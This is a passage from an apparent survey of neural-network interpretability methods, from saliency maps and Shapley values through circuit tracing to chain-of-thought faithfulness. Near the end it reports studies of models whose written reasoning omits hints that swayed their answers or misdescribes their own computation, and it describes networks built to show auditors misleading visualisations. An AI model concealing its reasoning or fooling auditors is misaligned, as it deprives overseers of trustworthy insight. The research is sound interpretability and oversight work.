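Saliency maps show where a small change would affect the output, which can be very different from what produced it. When all three inputs of the example unit are on, each derivative is only 0.010, although the inputs together raised the output from 0.002 to 0.998. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, a condition called saturation, so slightly reducing one input barely changes the output. Saturation was less of a problem in the 1990s because the averages also included cases where the sigmoid was steep.

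Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided up the output itself. Klaus-Robert Müller worked on both this paper and the one by Baehrens and colleagues. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. A unit k with relevance Rₖ gives each unit i that feeds it

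Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum over all inputs h of aₕwₕₖ),

where a is an activation and w a weight. In the example unit with everything on, each input contributes 4 of the 12 that the inputs supply, so each receives a third of 0.998, or 0.333. Saturation no longer matters because the calculation does not use the sigmoid's slope.

Keeping the total fixed does not determine the shares, as Bach and colleagues acknowledged. A rule could keep the total fixed while giving every input the same sign as the output, even if some inputs were evidence against the answer. The formula also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 4 and −3.9, their sum is 0.1, and they receive 40 and −39 times the unit's relevance. A common remedy is to add a constant to the size of the sum, as *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*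 did for the last layer of its networks. With a constant of 1, the shares fall to about 3.6 and −3.5 times the unit's relevance, but together they pass on only 9 per cent of it, and the rest is lost.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that the shares can depend on irrelevant details of how a network is built. For example, two networks can compute max(0, a − 1 − b) for non-negative inputs, the first by subtracting the 1 in the hidden layer and the second by subtracting it at the output. With a = 3 and b = 1, both output 1. If biases receive no relevance, propagation gives a and b scores of 2 and −1 in the first network, but 1.5 and −0.5 in the second.

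Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that would treat such networks alike and still handle saturation. Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program takes the derivatives at 20 to 300 points and averages them. Moving all three inputs of the example unit from 0 to 1 together raises its total from −6 to 6, through the steep part of the sigmoid. Each input receives

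(4/12) × (sigmoid(6) − sigmoid(−6)) = 0.332,

and the three scores add up to 0.995, which is exactly the change in the output. In the example with two networks, the method gives a and b 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because derivatives depend only on what a network computes.

The integrated gradients paper credited Baehrens and Simonyan for its use of derivatives. The mathematics came from economics, where Aumann and Shapley had used it in 1974 to divide a project's costs among its participants. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a few reasonable requirements singled out integrated gradients among the methods that follow a path from the baseline. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) supplied new proofs based on other sets of requirements. However, no such proof can determine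 which baseline to use. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in a photograph scores zero because its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero, even if the network relies on those pixels being black.

### Shapley values

Another way to divide the output comes from a 1953 result by Lloyd Shapley on sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the inputs join one at a time and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. For n inputs, this is

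φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. In the example unit, an input that arrives first adds 0.117, one that arrives second adds 0.762 and one that arrives third adds 0.117. The average is 0.332, the same as for integrated gradients.

The two methods can also disagree. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it stays smaller than x₂ as both rise together. The Shapley method raises the inputs one at a time and gives each half the credit, since the output rises only when the second one is raised. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They objected more strongly to the amount of computation the Shapley method needs, since a 100 by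 100 image has 10,000 inputs and far too many possible orders to try them all.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP to calculate or approximate Shapley values. They pointed out that LIME and relevance propagation also explain an output as a sum of one score per input, and proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements for such sums. One is that the scores must add up to the actual output. LIME's fit to the example unit doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives 1.159 instead of 0.998 when all three inputs are on. SHAP's general version keeps LIME's procedure but replaces its distance weights, which users had to choose, with weights that produce Shapley values. The paper's references lead back to game theory, not to the sensitivity analysis of the 1990s.

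SHAP still requires a definition of what it means for an input to be absent. Replacing absent inputs with values from other cases can create unrealistic combinations, a problem TREPAN also had. Averaging only over cases that match the remaining inputs avoids this, but can give credit to an input the network ignores. For example, suppose the network's output is a, and b always equals a in the data. Knowing either input then reveals the output, so the two share the credit.

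### Changing the input to excite a unit

Derivatives with respect to the input can also guide a search for a new input. In *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* (1989), Linden and Kindermann chose a desired output, kept the weights fixed and used backpropagation to adjust the input until the network produced that output. They proposed using this method to examine what features a network detects and to test how reliable it is. They found that the result depended on the starting point.

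For the example unit to output 0.9, its inputs must add up to 2.05. The derivatives for a, b and c are always equal, so the search raises all three by the same amount. It ends at (0.68, 0.68, 0.68) if it starts from zero, and at (1.35, 0.35, 0.35) if it starts with only a on. Both are correct inversions, but the unit would never receive either one, because its inputs are always 0 or 1.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used the same kind of search, which they called activation maximisation, to find images that strongly excited a chosen hidden unit. Simonyan and colleagues applied their technique to whole classes by looking for the image that maximised

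S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the second term discourages extreme pixel values. They used the class score S before the softmax function, because the search could raise the final probability just by making the other classes less likely. They cited Erhan and colleagues but not Linden and Kindermann.

Such searches often produce patterns of fine noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got much clearer pictures by adding restrictions, such as requiring the image to still excite the unit after small shifts, rotations and changes of size. They argued that optimised pictures could separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. If the photographs that most excite a unit all show buildings against the sky, either the buildings or the sky could be responsible, and an optimised picture may show which. But the restrictions also affect how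 the picture looks, so a natural-looking result may come more from them than from the network.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks that produced deliberately misleading feature visualisations. They added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from the artificial images that arise during the search for a visualisation. The network classified photographs as before, but its visualisations showed patterns the researchers had chosen. An unscrupulous developer could fool an auditor this way. The researchers also found that ordinary networks processed feature visualisations differently from photographs through many of their layers, so the visualisations may mislead even when nobody intends it.

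### Tests with random weights

Attributions are hard to test because nobody knows the correct scores for a large network. A common test is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the output might fall only because the altered image was unlike anything in the training data.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations changed when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. They also compared explanations from networks trained on correct labels with those from networks trained on random labels.

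Randomising the network's weights changed the maps of plain derivatives. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative signals as they pass backwards through the network, hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without learning anything. People had found them convincing because the outlines matched the objects in the photographs. As with Elman's tree and the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, much of what looked meaningful came from the data and the design of the network.

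Integrated gradients also produced similar-looking pictures with random weights, partly because its formula multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline. If the image is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, only pixels in the digit can have a score, so the digit's shape appears whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the comparison had ignored whether scores were positive or negative and had included pixels that were bound to score zero. When they corrected both, the scores from trained and random networks were uncorrelated. The pictures can still mislead, since a user who sees the same digit in both may think that they agree.

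Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and units that were very active before probably still contribute strongly, so we should expect some similarity between the maps made before and after randomisation. They also showed that an uninformative map can easily pass. The test can therefore identify a method that ignores the weights, but passing it does not show that a method is accurate.

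### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores. For sufficiently varied classes of models, including neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input.

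Suppose two models each have a single input x, and one computes x while the other computes 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, any method whose scores add up to the change in output must give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, a loan applicant who saw that positive score and increased x slightly would raise the output of the first model and lower the output of the second. The plain derivative shows this difference, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients solved the problem of saturation by measuring the whole change from the baseline, but this applicant needs to know the effect of a small change from the current value of x.

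The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores alone. It does not show that the scores mislead for every trained network. A user who also knew that the model was nearly linear between the baseline and the input could safely draw that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended first deciding what the explanation is for, then querying the model directly. For example, a user can enter a higher income to see whether the decision changes. They found that simple repeated queries could outperform more complex attribution methods.

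### Attribution for language models

Before large language models became common, *What is relevant in a text document?* used relevance propagation to score how much each word counted for or against a document's category. Derivatives are harder to interpret for words than for pixels, because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each token into a vector, and a program can take derivatives with respect to it, but most points on the line from a baseline to that vector don't correspond to any word.

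Transformers also needed new propagation rules. AttnLRP, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), extended relevance propagation to attention layers, where activations multiply one another. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) then argued in *Revisiting LRP* that existing rules for transformers left out the signals that encode a word's position, so their share of the relevance was lost and the total was no longer preserved.

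Scores for individual words miss effects that depend on combinations of words. In the example unit, a and b each add 0.117 when on alone, but together they add 0.878, so 0.645 comes from the combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looked for such interactions in language models by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changed. By assuming that only a few combinations matter, it could handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, its descriptions reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that scored words one at a time. SPEX needs only the model's outputs, so the researchers could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public.

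Removing words many times takes a lot of computation with a large model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry trained a method to predict the effects of removal from attention weights, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token. Averaging these weights had proved unreliable. The trained method did about as well as methods that used many removals, with much less computation. Using it to discard unimportant passages from the text supplied with a question improved the model's answers.

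The Jacobian lens of July 2026 returned to averaging derivatives, as Guo and Uhrig had done, although no influence is documented. It has the weakness that Baehrens and colleagues had found in averages, since an effect that occurs in only a few kinds of prompt may not show up.

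## Removing and altering parts to find what they do

A derivative predicts the effect of a slight change to a network. To find out everything a unit contributes, an investigator can switch it off, run the network again and see what goes wrong. Clusters and probes don't show whether a network uses what they find, but switching units off can help to answer that question.

### Trimming a network to its skeleton

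In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as

error without the unit − error with the unit,

where the error is the total over the training examples. They did not trust the weights to show this. A unit with large outgoing weights may matter little if its effects cancel, if the units it feeds are already near saturation, or if its activation hardly varies, in which case a bias could replace it.

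Measuring relevance exactly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. To save computation, Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying each unit's activation by a gate α. The unit works normally when α is 1 and has no influence when α is 0. They estimated relevance as −∂E/∂α at α = 1, which backpropagation can calculate for all units at once. The estimate assumes that the error changes at a constant rate as α goes from 1 to 0.

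That assumption is poor for the example unit. With all three inputs on and a desired output of 1, removing input a raises the error |t − y| by 0.117, but the derivative gives an estimate of 0.010. Over all eight cases, the true relevance of a is 1.52 and the estimate is 0.43. But the procedure used only the ranking of the units, and the estimates for a, b and c are all too low by the same amount, so their ranking is unchanged.

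The choice of error measure could change the ranking of units. One small network had to respond when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four of its inputs were off (the exception, which covers one case in 16). One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. With the absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher, because the slope of the squared error is almost zero for cases the network already gets right.

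In another test, input A alone determined the answer, while B and C were merely correlated with it. The weights (3.15, 1.23 and 0.83) followed the correlations, but only A had a relevance much above zero. A third network learned to use seven features to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings, although either of two pairs of features was enough. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the least relevant input and retrained the network. All 100 runs ended with one of those two pairs, which random removal would achieve in 9.5 per cent of runs.

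They thought a reader might prefer a simple network that was right in 95 per cent of cases to a complex one that was always right, because a few rules could describe the simple one. Trimming also helped networks learn. On one logical task, networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17 per cent of runs, while those trimmed from eight units to four never failed. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation*, a 1991 follow-up, focused on faster learning, smaller networks and better generalisation.

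### Damage as a model of brain injury

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice used a damaged network to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients may read RIVER as "ocean". They also confuse words that look alike and find abstract words harder than concrete ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993) pointed out in *Deep Dyslexia* that nobody understood why such different symptoms occurred together in virtually all known patients. Hinton and Shallice trained a recurrent network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, then damaged it. The damaged network made both visual errors and errors of meaning.

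*Attractor dynamics in word recognition* attributed this mixture to the network's attractors, the stable patterns of activation into which it settles. Each attractor in this network represents a word's meaning and draws in the patterns around it. CAT and COT are spelled similarly, so they start the network in similar states, which it has to learn to separate. Damage shifts the boundaries between attractors, so the network can settle into a neighbouring attractor, whose word may resemble the original in spelling or meaning.

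One injury could therefore produce both kinds of error. But the intact network made the same mixture of errors when the researchers degraded its input, and so did people without dyslexia when they tried to recognise degraded words. So the errors are a poor guide to which part has failed.

### What a single removal can miss

Suppose that a, b and c in the example unit are the outputs of three earlier units, all at 1. Switching off any one of them lowers the output only from 0.998 to 0.881, so an investigator who tried each in turn would conclude that none of them mattered much. Switching off two lowers the output to 0.119. If only a and b are on at the start, removing either one lowers the output from 0.881 to 0.119. The effect of removing a unit therefore depends on which others are active, and an investigator may have to remove units in combination. GPT-2 small, the language model in several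 of the later experiments, has 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, which makes more than 10,000 pairs to test.

The investigator also has to choose a value to replace the removed activation. Suppose c is 1 for every input the network receives. It always adds 4 to the total, so in practice the example unit computes "a or b". Setting c to zero changes this to "a and b", so c seems to matter even though it carries no information about the input. Replacing c with its average, 1, changes nothing. Many researchers now replace activations with their averages, a method called mean ablation.

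### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it has for another input. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on an ordinary input and record the output (the clean run).
2. Run it on an input that differs in one respect, and save the activations (the altered run).
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value and let the later layers respond.
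4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the altered run.

A large movement shows that the component can pass on the difference between the two inputs. Elman's 1991 analysis did not include such a test, which could have used "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" as the two inputs.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the reasoning behind such experiments from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches for which the patient takes aspirin, which also affects their health. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues gave a neuron or an attention head the role of the aspirin, as an intermediate step between the model's input and its output.

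They used the method to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined three effects of changing "nurse" to "man", each of which compares the new ratio with the original one:

- The total effect is the result of simply changing the word. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
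- The indirect effect is the result of keeping "nurse" but giving one component the activation it has for "man", which is activation patching.
- The direct effect is the result of changing the word while holding that component at its activation for "nurse".

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. When a and b both turn on in the example unit, most of the rise in output comes from their combination, and neither the direct nor the indirect effect of a includes that part. In the language models, however, the two effects did roughly add up to the total, which surprised the researchers.

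Changing only 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect on one set of sentences as changing all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were in two middle layers. The other 134 may still have mattered, because many of them reduced the effect and could have cancelled one another's contributions. Vig and colleagues also tested a copy of the model with random weights, and the total effect in sentences about professions fell from 112 to 0.12. Training had therefore produced the bias. Elman's tree of words had lacked this comparison with a random-weight model.

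They took their theory from Judea Pearl and other specialists in causal inference. As an example of earlier causal work, they cited the experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered a network's activations partway through a sentence.

### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to explain a whole behaviour rather than rank components. They studied how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the right name's score before the softmax was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

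To trace the computation, Wang and colleagues generalised Vig and colleagues' approach into path patching. Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all the later layers, whereas path patching sends it only along routes that run from one head to a chosen destination without passing through any other head. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed any clue to the answer. They first found the heads that acted directly on the output, then the heads that acted on those, and so on back towards the input.

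The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Link the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position |
| Induction heads | Provide a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
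| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments to test the roles of several classes of attention heads. If a name mover head copies whatever name it attends to, its weights should turn the representation of a name into a high score for that name. The name had one of the five highest scores more than 95 per cent of the time for name movers, and less than 20 per cent of the time for an average head.

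They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. First, they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the difference in scores between the names. They called this faithfulness, although it compares performance rather than the process that produces the answer.

A circuit could pass that test and still be only half of the explanation, because if a model has two separate mechanisms and either is enough, one alone will perform perfectly. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model. Performance should fall equally in both, and it did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original difference in scores, so the circuit failed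 this test.

The third test, minimality, is whether removing each head makes a difference once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. Every head made a difference, though for some it was as small as 1 per cent of the original. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well as the full circuit on the first test and about as badly in the search for the worst sets. Only the tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete.

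The circuit also suggested where the model would fail, which Diederich had wanted explanations to do. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. Inserting an extra mention of "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4 per cent. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

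They did not intervene on the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each position in the text separately, although the model could not do the task when every MLP except the first was removed. The task has remained a common test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because researchers can compare new results with the known circuit.

### Attribution graphs

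Attention heads are large components that can do unrelated jobs in different sentences. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from learned features instead. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, a transcoder computes what an MLP layer would have produced from them. At layer k, its features have the activations

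aₖ = JumpReLU(W_enc xₖ),

where xₖ is the vector the layer receives and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The reconstructed output of MLP layer m is

ŷₘ = sum over layers k ≤ m of W_dec(k→m) aₖ,

so a feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. Training balances reconstruction error against sparsity, as for a sparse autoencoder.

Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The test left out tokens the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

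To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the replacement model's errors back in as fixed terms and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. It also makes the links between features simple. The link from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

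where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from one to the other. The links into a feature add up to its total before the threshold. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, for example, adds 1 to the total of the feature it feeds.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program has to prune the graph. For each node, it scales the sizes of the incoming links so that they add up to 1, then follows every path to the output. Suppose the output gets 0.5 of its input from a feature, 0.3 directly from a word and 0.2 from an error term, and the feature gets 0.8 from the word and 0.2 from another error term. The word's influence is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the errors account for the other 0.3. Removing the nodes and links with little influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent.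 The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first, and the graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin", while a shortcut ran more directly from Dallas to the answer.

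The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They chose the groups of features before measuring any effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the state is a real intermediate step.

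These tests are good because they check specific predictions, but Lindsey and colleagues noted that not every result is independent evidence. Their procedure holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so some direct effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. They considered effects on the model's answers to be the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually picked the range of layers that produced the largest effect, which makes agreement easier to obtain.

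### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even their successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with erratic capitals and spelling, the graph at those words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

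Frozen attention patterns hide another part of the computation. When a model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it chose "B" because of features active on that letter, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

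A graph also leaves out inactive features, although the model's answer may depend on their having been suppressed. In Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, an investigator has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

The replacement model can also reach the right result by a different process from the original model's. A feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its measured effect on other features in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

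Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and other researchers have extended it:

- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a model that processes images as well as text, but human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph.
- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced only the differences between a base model and a version trained for reasoning. When the second wrote "Wait" after proposing the answer 70, the graph showed no meaningful contribution from the 70 itself. The word may therefore be weaker evidence that the model had noticed a mistake than it appears to be.
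- *DifFRACT* (2026) built graphs for image generators. Features chosen from a graph were better than features that were merely active together at changing an object's usual colour without destroying the object. In one of the generators, however, they still destroyed a third of the objects.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applied circuit tracing to linear probes, to find out how the network computes the information they detect.
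- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to group the features. It tested one model on a limited set of tasks and ignored the links between features when forming the groups.

### Backup components

Removing a part can change how the rest of the network works. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the difference in scores between the names fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads had taken over, several of which had behaved differently before. Mozer and Smolensky had also been surprised that their networks often still met the performance criterion after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. That may simply mean the unit was superfluous, whereas the name movers had been doing the job until their removal.

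Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly turns off units and so encourages a network to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect, in language models trained without dropout.

Path patching avoids part of the problem because it measures a head's direct effect on the output while preventing other heads from responding. Wang and colleagues could therefore identify the name movers even though the model did almost as well without them. Path patching doesn't reveal the backup heads, so they had to remove the name movers and repeat the search. For an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour, the backups matter as much as the heads that normally produce it.

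### Changes that open an unused route

Because many representations are spread across many neurons, researchers often change activations along one direction instead of replacing a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this method can produce the expected change in output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

A network with three hidden units, A, B and C, shows how. A and B both copy the input, while C is always 0. The output is A + 2C, so B has no effect on it, and inputs of 0 and 1 give outputs of 0 and 1. Suppose an investigator runs the network on each input, then patches the direction in which B and C rise together from the second run into the first. Because B + C is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, the patch sets both B and C to 0.5. The output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it would if this direction normally carried the input's value to the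 output. Yet only A normally carries that value, and the patch has not changed A.

Patching each unit separately would expose the mistake, since only A changes the output. An investigator can also check whether the network ever reaches the altered state by itself. Here it does not, because C is always 0 unless patched. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad and would also rule out sensible explanations. In a distributed representation, a direction the network really uses may include a part the next layer ignores.

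This possibility slightly weakens the evidence from Giulianelli and colleagues' experiment. Pushing activations along a probe's direction improved the network's choice of verb, which shows that the direction can affect the verb, but not that the network normally uses it that way. A similar question applies to Anthropic's experiments that force features to negative values, which those features never have in ordinary use.

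### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that different algorithms could match the same network under intervention, and that a single algorithm could match several sets of directions in the network.

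The example unit can also be read in more than one way. "Yes if a and b are on, or if c is on with at least one of them" gives the right answer in all eight cases. So does "yes if b and c are on, or if a is on with at least one of them". Nothing in the unit favours either rule. An investigator could find support for the first in the partial sum 4a + 4b, which shows whether none, one or both of a and b are on, and for the second in 4b + 4c.

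One response is to require several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation, as in a framework that Méloux and colleagues referred to. This can help, since Wang and colleagues' completeness test separated two circuits that performed about equally well alone. It can't help in choosing between the two readings of the example unit, because they describe the same calculation in different words.

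Another response is that some purposes do not require a unique explanation. Either reading of the example unit predicts its yes-or-no answers perfectly, which is all a user needs. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to find every circuit that can produce it. The problem is most serious for researchers who want to say which algorithm a network has learned. Mozer and Smolensky's trains already had two equally good pairs of features, and a researcher who trimmed the network only once would have found only one pair.

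## Explanations in words from the model itself

Language models made it possible to ask a network in words why it gave an answer, say which part of the reply was unclear, and ask again. Moore and Swartout had complained that expert systems could not handle such follow-up questions. But a fluent reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because the model learned from text full of people giving reasons and can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer.

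A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a written explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and reasons given afterward a post-hoc rationale. They can also train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in words, which avoids relying on the model's own account.

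Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong explanation of its own arithmetic in the study that traced how it got from Dallas to Austin. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one the attribution graph showed.

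### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know the true reason for a model's answer, so they plant one and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues did this with a set of hard reasoning tasks. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote chains of thought that justified the wrong option without mentioning the bias.

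In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The team gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a mark beside one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed one is not necessarily complete. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

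Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the suggestion 53.9 per cent of the time.

Such scores also depend on how researchers classify the text. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For users' suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance. A keyword search in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found acknowledgements in 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. But a keyword is weak evidence of acknowledgement, since a model may mention a suggestion in order to reject it.

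*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argued that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B first, and the reasoning it then writes about B might determine its answer. The text would omit one cause but correctly report another. That may be enough for a reader who wants to check the argument, but not for one who wants to know whether the model was just agreeing with the user.

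Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depended on its chain of thought. They cut the chain short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed, much as other researchers remove parts of a network to see their effect. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably from task to task.

### When a model has to write things down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to expect this variation by distinguishing tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from those for which it only tends to. The paper had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and was endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper.

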